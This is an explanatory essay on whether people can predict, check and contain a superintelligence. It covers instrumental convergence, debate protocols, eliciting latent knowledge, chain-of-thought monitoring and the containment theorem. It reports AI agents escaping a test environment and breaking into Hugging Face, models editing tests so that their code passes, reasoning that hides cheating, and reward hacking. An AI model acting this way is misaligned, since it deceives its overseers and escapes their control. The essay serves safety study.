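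This kind of predictability can reduce performance. Suppose a chess program playing against an amateur may choose only from five moves that she lists before each of its turns. She will never face a move she hadn't considered, and the program will probably still beat her, because it chooses among the five much better than she does. But it will sometimes have to pass up a stronger move that she didn't list. Whether a company would accept a similar handicap probably depends on what its competitors are doing.

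Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. To trust a system, people need to know that none of its actions will be disastrous, which is different from knowing what it will do next. Complete safety may still be impossible for other reasons, including some given in arguments that nobody could control a superintelligence.

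### Predicting performance on new tasks

Statistical prediction of how AI systems perform has become more systematic. An average test score is a poor guide to how a system will do on a task that wasn't in the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes rating tasks and systems on the same scales. Each question gets 18 ratings, from 0 to 5 or more, for how much it demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. A system's results on many questions then give its ability level on each scale, which is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

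Suppose a system's ability is 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in some field of knowledge. If a new question demands 3 of each, the system should be able to do the reasoning but will probably fail because it lacks the knowledge. In practice, a statistical model can estimate the system's chance of success from the question's 18 demands and how hard the answer is to guess. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version of the test collection has 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and 289,944 ratings, 18 for each question.

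These forecasts are compatible with Vinge's principle because they predict whether an answer will be right without predicting the answer itself. Similarly, a teacher can expect a gifted pupil to solve a problem that the teacher can't.

The method is weakest at the high levels of ability that matter most for predicting a superintelligence. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a related approach with 19,535 questions. None reaches level 5 on any scale, and only a small proportion reach level 4. All the questions require language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. If a system answered every question correctly, its examiners would learn that its abilities were above the top of the test, but not how far above. Harder questions would help for as long as people could write and mark them.

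An ability profile also describes only what a system can do, not what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues that evaluators should measure these tendencies, or propensities, too. For example, two office workers may be equally able to read their colleagues' email, but one may be more likely to do it, which matters to their employer.

### Knowing the goal

The observer at the chess match could predict the result because she knew the stronger player was trying to win. If he had secretly bet on his opponent, she would have confidently predicted the wrong result, and his extra skill would have helped him lose convincingly. Predicting results therefore requires knowing the goal, and the goals of AI systems are much harder to know outside games.

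*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even without knowing its final goal, people can look for intermediate goals that would be useful for almost any final goal.

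The first way worked for Deep Blue because its programmers wrote the aim of the game into the program. Companies train language models by rewarding behaviour they like, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value collecting keys. When the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Anyone who had watched it in training could reasonably have predicted that it would open the chests.

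A reward can also differ from what its designers intended. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head, which hid the dry plants, and stopped watering.

Even a correct prediction of the result may omit what matters most to people. In chess, nobody minds which moves the winner made, but a superintelligence could harm people in reaching its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Someone who had predicted only that it would find a cure would have been right about the result but would have missed the harm done to find it.

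Thorstad thinks such examples prove little about advanced systems, because they involve very simple agents or crude goals written by hand. Language models have a good grasp of what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

He is right that a system with this much understanding is unlikely to misread an instruction as badly as Russell's system does. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own, and understanding a value is different from having it. A successful con artist, for example, understands honesty very well without being honest. According to a technical report by OpenAI, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and their developers had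 not foreseen this.

### If nobody can predict it, why expect disaster?

Critics have noticed that people who worry about superintelligence often say nobody can predict what it will do, but also predict that it will do something terrible. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that the same is true of AI: "No one can foresee those futures!" He regards catastrophe as one distant possibility among many and thinks people should go ahead with developing AI. He also suspects that the longer people think about the future in the abstract, the more pessimistic they become, because destruction is easier to describe than a world that keeps working.

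Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that ignorance is no reason to feel safe. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, but it would be odd to conclude that everything would be fine. He adds that Cowen can't show that the danger is small by listing many other possibilities. The aliens might be missionaries, or scientists, or in need of uranium, but listing a hundred possibilities doesn't give each a 1% chance.

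Past cases don't settle the question either, because the answer depends on which ones are chosen. None of the major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the newer species replaced the older one every time.

Alexander wins this exchange, but mostly by showing that Cowen's conclusion doesn't follow. Ignorance can't support Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction. He says that someone who knows nothing about whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should give it a probability of 50%, but that can't be a general rule. Applied to whether bloxors are entirely red, entirely blue or entirely green, it would give probabilities that add up to 150%. Alexander also doesn't refute Cowen's point about how easily people imagine destruction, which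 is a good reason to be wary of a long chain of plausible steps.

The objection would be strongest if people could predict nothing about a superintelligence. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis* describes a view close to this, traced to Vinge, that compares the arrival of superintelligence to the edge of a black hole. The same entry points out that the copying argument doesn't show that nothing can be predicted, because someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could still predict that it would probably achieve them. To predict danger without knowing the goals, pessimists need Bostrom's third way of predicting behavior.

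### Goals that suit almost any purpose

Bostrom holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. But he also thinks agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, which is known as instrumental convergence. An agent that stops existing can't count sand, so it has a reason to keep existing. If someone changes its goal, less sand will get counted, so it has a reason to prevent that too. The intermediate goals Bostrom lists also include improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

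These tendencies have exceptions. Bostrom notes that software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any one copy. An agent might even change its own goals on purpose, for example so that others will trust its promises.

A small example shows why keeping options open is useful for so many goals. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, and staying on lets an agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten. Thorstad discusses a much more general 2021 theorem of this kind by Alexander Turner and colleagues. But the nine outcomes count separately only if the agent might care about the differences between them. Training also doesn't assign goals at random, and if it reliably made agents willing to shut down, the nine-in-ten figure wouldn't apply to them.

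In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He still finds less convergence than Bostrom does. In any single decision between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, she is slightly biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to one certain outcome, a third leads to a coin toss between two others, and the value of each outcome to Sia is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme, so Sia will choose each certain act about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%.

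That is far from seizing the planet. Gallow finds that Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He concludes that all this "at best weakly" supports the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. He finds no general bias towards self-improvement, partly because Sia can't be sure what she would choose afterwards. Yampolskiy, despite his proof of unpredictability, predicts that every sufficiently intelligent agent will want to become as intelligent as possible, but Gallow's results don't support that prediction.

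One-off decisions are a poor test of whether Sia would seek resources, though, since resources are mostly useful for later decisions. The bias towards having more choices later is closer to what worries people, but Gallow distinguishes it from a bias towards power or survival. If Sia's only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first is fairly easy to accept, but it doesn't establish the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe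 has to show that an AI would lack comparable scruples, and he thinks the leading arguments don't.

Thorstad's criticism refutes the claim that catastrophe follows from intelligence and a goal alone, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have scruples. People can foresee that a superintelligence with a long-term goal would have some reason to avoid being switched off, but not how much that reason would affect its decisions unless they know what else it values. Being able to foresee that reason contradicts Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee anything relevant, but it doesn't support a confident forecast of disaster.

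The prediction that a system will seek power would become more reliable as the system became more powerful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves that people often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing its goals. For example, a fleet of ships gives more power than a printing press to someone who wants to trade, but less to someone who wants converts. Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as before, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, though by then people would have little time to act on finding out whether the prediction was right.

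## Can people check the work of a more intelligent system?

People can examine a system's proposal before acting on it, even if they couldn't have predicted it. Hardly anyone could have guessed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but a mathematics student can check it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, judge the work of stronger ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists methods such as having a system criticise its own answers and having two systems argue. All of these methods depend on an answer being easier to judge than to produce.

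Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, although whether it must be easier is roughly the P versus NP problem, which is unsolved. But some claims have no known short proof to check, such as the claim that no route through all of Sweden's towns is shorter than the best one found.

### Questioning a stronger mind

An interactive proof gets round this by letting the checker ask questions. Imagine a colour-blind man whose friend says that two socks that look identical to him are different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she can see a difference, she will always be right. If she is bluffing, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty right answers in a row would therefore convince him that the socks are different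 colours, even though he can't see the difference himself.

A checker can also use questions to test a calculation that is too long to repeat. One such calculation is adding up a formula's value over every setting of some on/off switches, where on counts as 1 and off as 0. With 300 switches, there are far too many values to add. With two switches, x and y, the formula 1 + x + 2xy gives 1, 1, 2 and 4 over the four settings, for a total of 8.

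A liar claims that the total is 9. The checker asks him to add up over y only and give her the resulting formula in x. The true formula is 2 + 4x, which is 2 when x is 0 and 6 when x is 1, for a total of 8. The liar needs a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so he says 2 + 5x. The checker then picks a random number, say 10, and substitutes it for x. The liar's formula gives 52, but the original formula, added up over y, gives 11 + 31 = 42. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if she picks from a million numbers, he has at most one chance in a million of avoiding detection.

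With 300 switches she can't do the last sum herself, so she makes him justify it in the same way, settling one switch each round. After 300 rounds she only has to work out the original formula once. More complicated formulas give curves instead of lines, which can cross a few more times, but she can make up for that by picking from a larger range of numbers.

In 1992 the computer scientist Adi Shamir published a proof that this kind of questioning works for a large class of problems called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. The checker needs only modest computing power, however clever or dishonest the prover is. This is the best theoretical reason to think that people could check a mind far more intelligent than their own.

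The result covers only claims with exact mathematical definitions. The checker caught the liar by setting a switch to 10, which makes sense in a formula but not for a real switch. A person can judge whether a contract clause is fair, but no formula defines fairness, so the checker has nowhere to substitute a 10. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false once the calculation can consult a "black box" such as human judgement, which gives answers without revealing how it reached them.

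### Two systems and a judge

Competition between two provers can restore the guarantee. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides who won. Each system is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

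A judge can use a debate to check a count of primes, for example, without counting them. Suppose a debater called Alice overstates the number of primes below a trillion by one. The judge asks her how many there are in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They split that half in two and repeat the process. After about 40 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In total, the judge does about 40 additions and one primality test.

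A judge who answers questions unaided can handle only the problems in P, and one who checks a single system's answers can handle those in NP. With two perfect debaters, she can handle those in PSPACE. She also doesn't have to read much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads 30 bits to find the gate, then 3 more to check it.

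In a small early experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems, the debaters, chose which pixels to reveal. They could choose pixels selectively but couldn't lie about them. Debate always needs some evidence that the debaters can't misreport, so two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if neither can show it.

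### When the honest side can't find the flaw

In each of these examples, Bob knows where Alice's mistake is. The theory guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what can happen without it. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her thousand claims is false. But to say which one, he would have to make progress on finding the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. If the judge checks a few of Alice's claims, they will almost certainly be true, so the check won't distinguish her argument from one that is entirely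 correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause much trouble in practice, because Bob could explain why his test is easier to trust than Alice's search. They worry more about debates they ran between people on physics questions, where they found no reliable way to tell such arguments from honest ones. They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search for errors, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

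The 2023 work on doubly efficient debate partly fixes this problem. Its rules let the honest side win with a practical amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the argument is. But a debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that careful people could check, even though nobody will read most of it. This may be impossible for a system that reached its answer by a shortcut. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument people could judge can be far too long to produce even when one an AI could judge is quite short.

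*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) requires Bob only to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and no longer to find the flaw. In the factoring example, he can say that exactly one of the thousand claims is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true and her conclusion has no chance of being true. To earn points, Alice must pick a claim and show that his probability for it is too high or too low. The claim she picks will probably be true, so Bob's figure will be off by only a tenth of a percentage point and she will earn almost no points.

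This method also rejects some correct arguments. Bob can defeat a true conclusion by casting a little doubt on many claims, unless the argument can tolerate small errors. Rejecting some good work is much safer than accepting bad work, but it makes the protocol less useful. The method itself was not easy to check. An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which three of the current co-authors found and fixed.

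*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler method for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject correctly support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has a better than one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If she had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her argument, and his chance might be as low as one in 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too fragile.

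The two then debate the paper Bob chose in the same way, and repeat this until the question is simple enough for a person to answer. With five levels and a one in four chance at each, Bob would reach a false statement about once in a thousand debates. Five thousand debates would expose a false claim more than 99% of the time. That is a lot of human judgements for one claim, but far fewer than it would take to check all 9.5 billion statements at the bottom of a tree that splits 99 ways five times.

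Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Some arguments will still take a lot of work to check this way. A mathematical proof is about as fragile as an argument can be, since one false step can ruin it. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs, but there is no comparable tool for long chains of reasoning about law or economics, which can be just as fragile.

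### Debates in front of real judges

The theory assumes that the judge answers the last, simple question correctly. Experiments with real judges have mostly been encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and the accuracy of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%.

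But the debaters' main advantage in these experiments was that they had read the story. A judge could have caught up in an hour by reading it herself, but people could hardly catch up with a superintelligence that way. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, debate still beat a single adviser. However, its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was less consistent on tasks where the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see.

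Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a liking for jargon or for longer answers. They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four styles they tried had a clear effect on its own.

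The result may overstate the problem, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's words unchanged, so nobody could object to the jargon, as an opponent in a live debate could. But systems trained for a long time to win debates might find much more effective styles than the four the researchers chose.

### As the gap grows

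In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes when a system is much more capable than its overseer. They had many language models play four games against each other, with one side acting as the overseer and the other trying to beat it. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role in each game, then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

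They used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, until the chain reaches the target. Every link has to hold. Four links that each hold 85% of the time would all hold only 52% of the time. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, and with the best number of links for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success:

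| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two systems argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest of the four estimates, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. All four estimates fall further as the gap widens, though debate levels off at about 50%.

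These come from straight lines fitted to games in which models played their parts because a prompt told them to, so they aren't forecasts for a real superintelligence. The trends within the games are more informative. In debate, more capable models made better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the side planting the fault more than the side looking for it, mainly because weaker models often failed to write a working fault. So whether checking gets easier or harder as both sides improve can depend on how people set up the check.

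### What nobody can write down

The Navier–Stokes proof showed that a computer check can mislead people even in mathematics, and most other work has no exact statement for a computer to check. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI doing social science research. Its instructions probably won't tell it not to compare hundreds of subgroups and then write about the most surprising one. If it ran 100 comparisons where no real effect existed, about five would pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance. Someone who read only the finished paper would see one striking result and a correct calculation.

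Even software, which people can test automatically, can be hard to check. Li and colleagues mention AI systems that changed the tests instead of fixing the program and, in some cases, later behaved dishonestly in unrelated tasks.

Other mistakes show up too late. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute, which may be years after they signed it. By then, a company could have used the AI system that drafted the contract to draft thousands more.

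When nobody can wait for the outcome, people have to reward work that looks right to them. Liu and colleagues note that people who rate language models' answers for training often prefer flattering or persuasive answers to true ones. In the persuasion experiments, too, participants could hardly tell when claims were false. Random mistakes by raters mostly add noise to the training, but the system learns to produce errors that raters consistently reward.

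*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater could follow the rules and argue honestly while still pursuing some other objective. A fair win shows that the answer was good, but it provides much less evidence about the system that gave it.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

People could do much less checking if a system reported all the relevant information it had. As Barnes and Christiano describe this aim, a model that recommends a plan because it predicts certain consequences should also tell people what those consequences are. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called the problem of getting a system to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

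"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which the owner watches through a camera. She wants to train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", so she rewards answers that match what she can confirm. The AI could earn this reward equally well by reporting its own information about the diamond or by reporting what the owner would conclude from the picture. The answers differ only when the picture is misleading, and in those cases she doesn't know which answer to reward.

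Barnes and Christiano observed a related difficulty with human experts. An expert can rightly be 90% sure of far more things than she could make a layperson 90% sure of with a written argument. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance because she has seen thousands of scans. If she had to argue for it from the brightness of each spot on the film, the argument would be enormous, and she might miss a mistake in it. Her concept of a tumour keeps her reasoning short. The problem would be worse for a machine whose concepts had no human equivalent, because a radiologist can at least train students.

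Step 3 of the argument, that some minds could reason in ways people can't follow, poses the greatest problem for checking. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, it will ultimately rest on something a person fully understood. Debate can sometimes achieve this for knowledge that can be broken into steps, but it helps much less with knowledge that a system has absorbed from examples and can't break down.

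Another hope is that a capable system already has the right concepts and needs only a hint about which ones people mean. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Then they measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had recovered:

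(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. It typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. A model can therefore outperform the one that trains it, apparently because it already has much of the needed ability and doesn't copy every mistake. But GPT-4 typically recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what overseers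 need.

The experiment may also have been too easy. GPT-4 was trained on much human writing about the kinds of question in the language tasks, so the right concepts were probably easy to bring out. Nobody has written about things that only a superintelligence knows. A strong model might also learn to predict its human teachers' mistakes, as in the diamond example, if those mistakes follow a pattern.

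### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An overseer can then judge the reasoning as well as the answer. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a stronger model on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the cheating they were studying when it could read the chain of thought, and about 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

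But a chain of thought may leave out what influenced the model's answer. Also in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The two findings are compatible, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but may need written notes to get through a long programming task, much as a person needs paper for long division. If so, a chain of thought is most informative about work the model couldn't do without writing, and there is less of that work for a more capable model.

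Training can also make the reasoning less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for thoughts that looked like cheating, it kept cheating but its thoughts revealed less of it. They recommended that companies avoid this kind of training, even though it seems to improve the model's behaviour at first. OpenAI has since reported that the chain of thought in GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of 2026, is harder to monitor, so overseers can't count on the gains of 2025 to last.

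The alternative is to look inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish believing a model because of its record from believing it because of the content of its explanation. Researchers who want to judge the explanation have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can change any number in a network and repeat the experiment exactly. They can also test the model's written reasoning by replacing a crucial step with a wrong one and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on that step.

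## Does a mind beyond human understanding escape human control?

Step 5 of the argument, that people can't control a superintelligence, doesn't follow from the earlier steps alone, because people control many things they can't predict or fully check. One attempt to support this step is a mathematical theorem that got a lot of press in 2021.

### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The proof works like the one about programs that print the word "attack":

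1. Suppose someone has a procedure called Harm. Given any program and its input, it always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. If T halts, the new program goes on to harm people. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
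4. So anyone who wants to know whether T halts can ask Harm about the new program, without ever running it.
5. This works for every T, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Harm therefore can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks these even numbers in turn and opens a forbidden safe if it finds an exception. Nobody currently knows whether the program is harmless, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. In a test, the program got past two million without touching the safe, but this doesn't rule out an exception among larger numbers.

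Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. Predicting whether it will do harm would then mean predicting what every program does.

*The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, published by IMDEA Networks, where one of the researchers works, reported that the researchers had shown control "would not be possible". Their paper makes a milder claim, that in the best case, people who have to decide whether a machine is harmful will face an error rate that can be as small as they like but never zero. Aircraft inspectors also face an error rate that can't be reduced to zero.

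### Running only what someone has proved safe

The theorem depends on a demanding definition of containment, under which a strategy must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A strategy that blocks every program would prevent all the harmful runs but fail this test. The theorem doesn't rule out running only programs that someone has proved safe, if people are willing to block some harmless ones as well.

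*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks to humanity's survival, makes this point with an analogy. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that a finite proof can cover infinitely many possible runs of a program. The programmer looks for a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and rules out disaster. For example, a lift must never move with its doors open. It starts still, with its doors shut. The instruction to move works only when the doors are shut, and the instruction to open them works only when the lift is still. So no sequence of instructions, however long, can make the lift move with its doors open.

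Programmers already use this approach. Pérez-Acle mentions eBPF, which adds small programs to the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems entirely from operations that people have already proved safe, instead of building a system first and trying to prove it safe later.

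*Provably safe systems* (2023) extends the idea to machines that nobody understands. It accepts that people couldn't follow a proof about something as complicated as a large language model, but argues that they don't need to. A powerful AI could find the proof, and a checking program of a few hundred lines could confirm it. People would only need to understand the checking program and the statement it checked. The Riemann proof shows that people can confirm a result this way without being able to explain it. But nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model, and "this system will not harm anyone" is much harder to state exactly than the Riemann Hypothesis.

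### What a proof costs and leaves out

Alfonseca and colleagues considered allowing only restricted kinds of program but dismissed the idea. They say such programs can handle tasks like train scheduling, but not the problems people want a superintelligence to help with, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

The restrictions can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple rule on small artificial machines, rejecting any that contained the forbidden operation, even in a part the machine never reached. The rule admitted no dangerous machines, but it admitted only 72% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47% of those with five. Better rules would admit more safe programs, but they will always reject some.

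*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that a safety certificate automatically stays valid only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. It argues that anyone who wants to contain a system must give up some of its generality, some speed in checking it, or the exactness of the guarantee. These are real sacrifices, but people accept similar ones elsewhere. For example, an airline that redesigns a wing can't keep flying the plane on its old certificate.

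CSER also replies that designers don't have to let an AI run arbitrary programs. That reply is weaker than it was in 2021, because AI agents now write and run their own code. But someone who can't judge a program can reject it and ask for a simpler version. For example, the Goldbach program is easy to judge if it has to stop at two million.

According to Kang and Kim, even a valid proof of safety can fail if the checking program has a bug, the axioms contradict each other, the formal definition of safety doesn't capture what people mean by it, or the system people switch on differs from the one in the proof. A contradiction in the axioms is very unlikely. Bugs are more likely, since AI testing recently found three faults in Lean's kernel, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a false statement. Independent checkers help with bugs, but they don't help if the definition leaves out a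 kind of harm nobody thought of. *Provably safe systems* suggests starting with properties that are easy to state, such as those in cybersecurity.

Kang and Kim point out that even if a program is locked inside a sealed environment, someone still has to prove that every way out goes through the guard. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had left their test environment through a component with limited internet access.

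People might also want to use a trustworthy AI to judge whether other programs are safe. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a judge that is never wrong can't match people on every such question. Imagine a program that runs the judge on itself and does harm only if the verdict is "safe". That verdict would be false, so the judge can't give it, and the program never does harm. People who trust the judge can work this out and know the program is safe, even though the judge can never confirm it. But this gap appears in programs built around the judge's own verdict, and the judge could still be far better than people at assessing the programs anyone wants to run.

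### Accidents and opponents

Ordinary software rarely causes the trouble that the theorem describes. In an earlier version of the containment paper, also called *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) note that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that people can be as relaxed about a superintelligence.

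Pérez-Acle's experiments suggest why the two cases differ. He generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one he could identify. He then tested eight checkers against programs written to get a checker's verdict and do the opposite. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole time allowed was right, and the seven quicker ones were always wrong.

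One of those seven rejected everything. Its mistake was rejecting a harmless program, which sacrificed some usefulness but no safety. The theorem makes no distinction between rejecting a harmless program and accepting a harmful one, but someone guarding against catastrophe should worry far more about the second. A cautious gatekeeper can therefore block harmful programs even from a clever opponent, as long as whoever employs it can tolerate many refusals.

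### What people conclude from the gap

Suppose that people will never fully understand a superintelligence. Writers who accept this, or something close to it, still recommend very different things.

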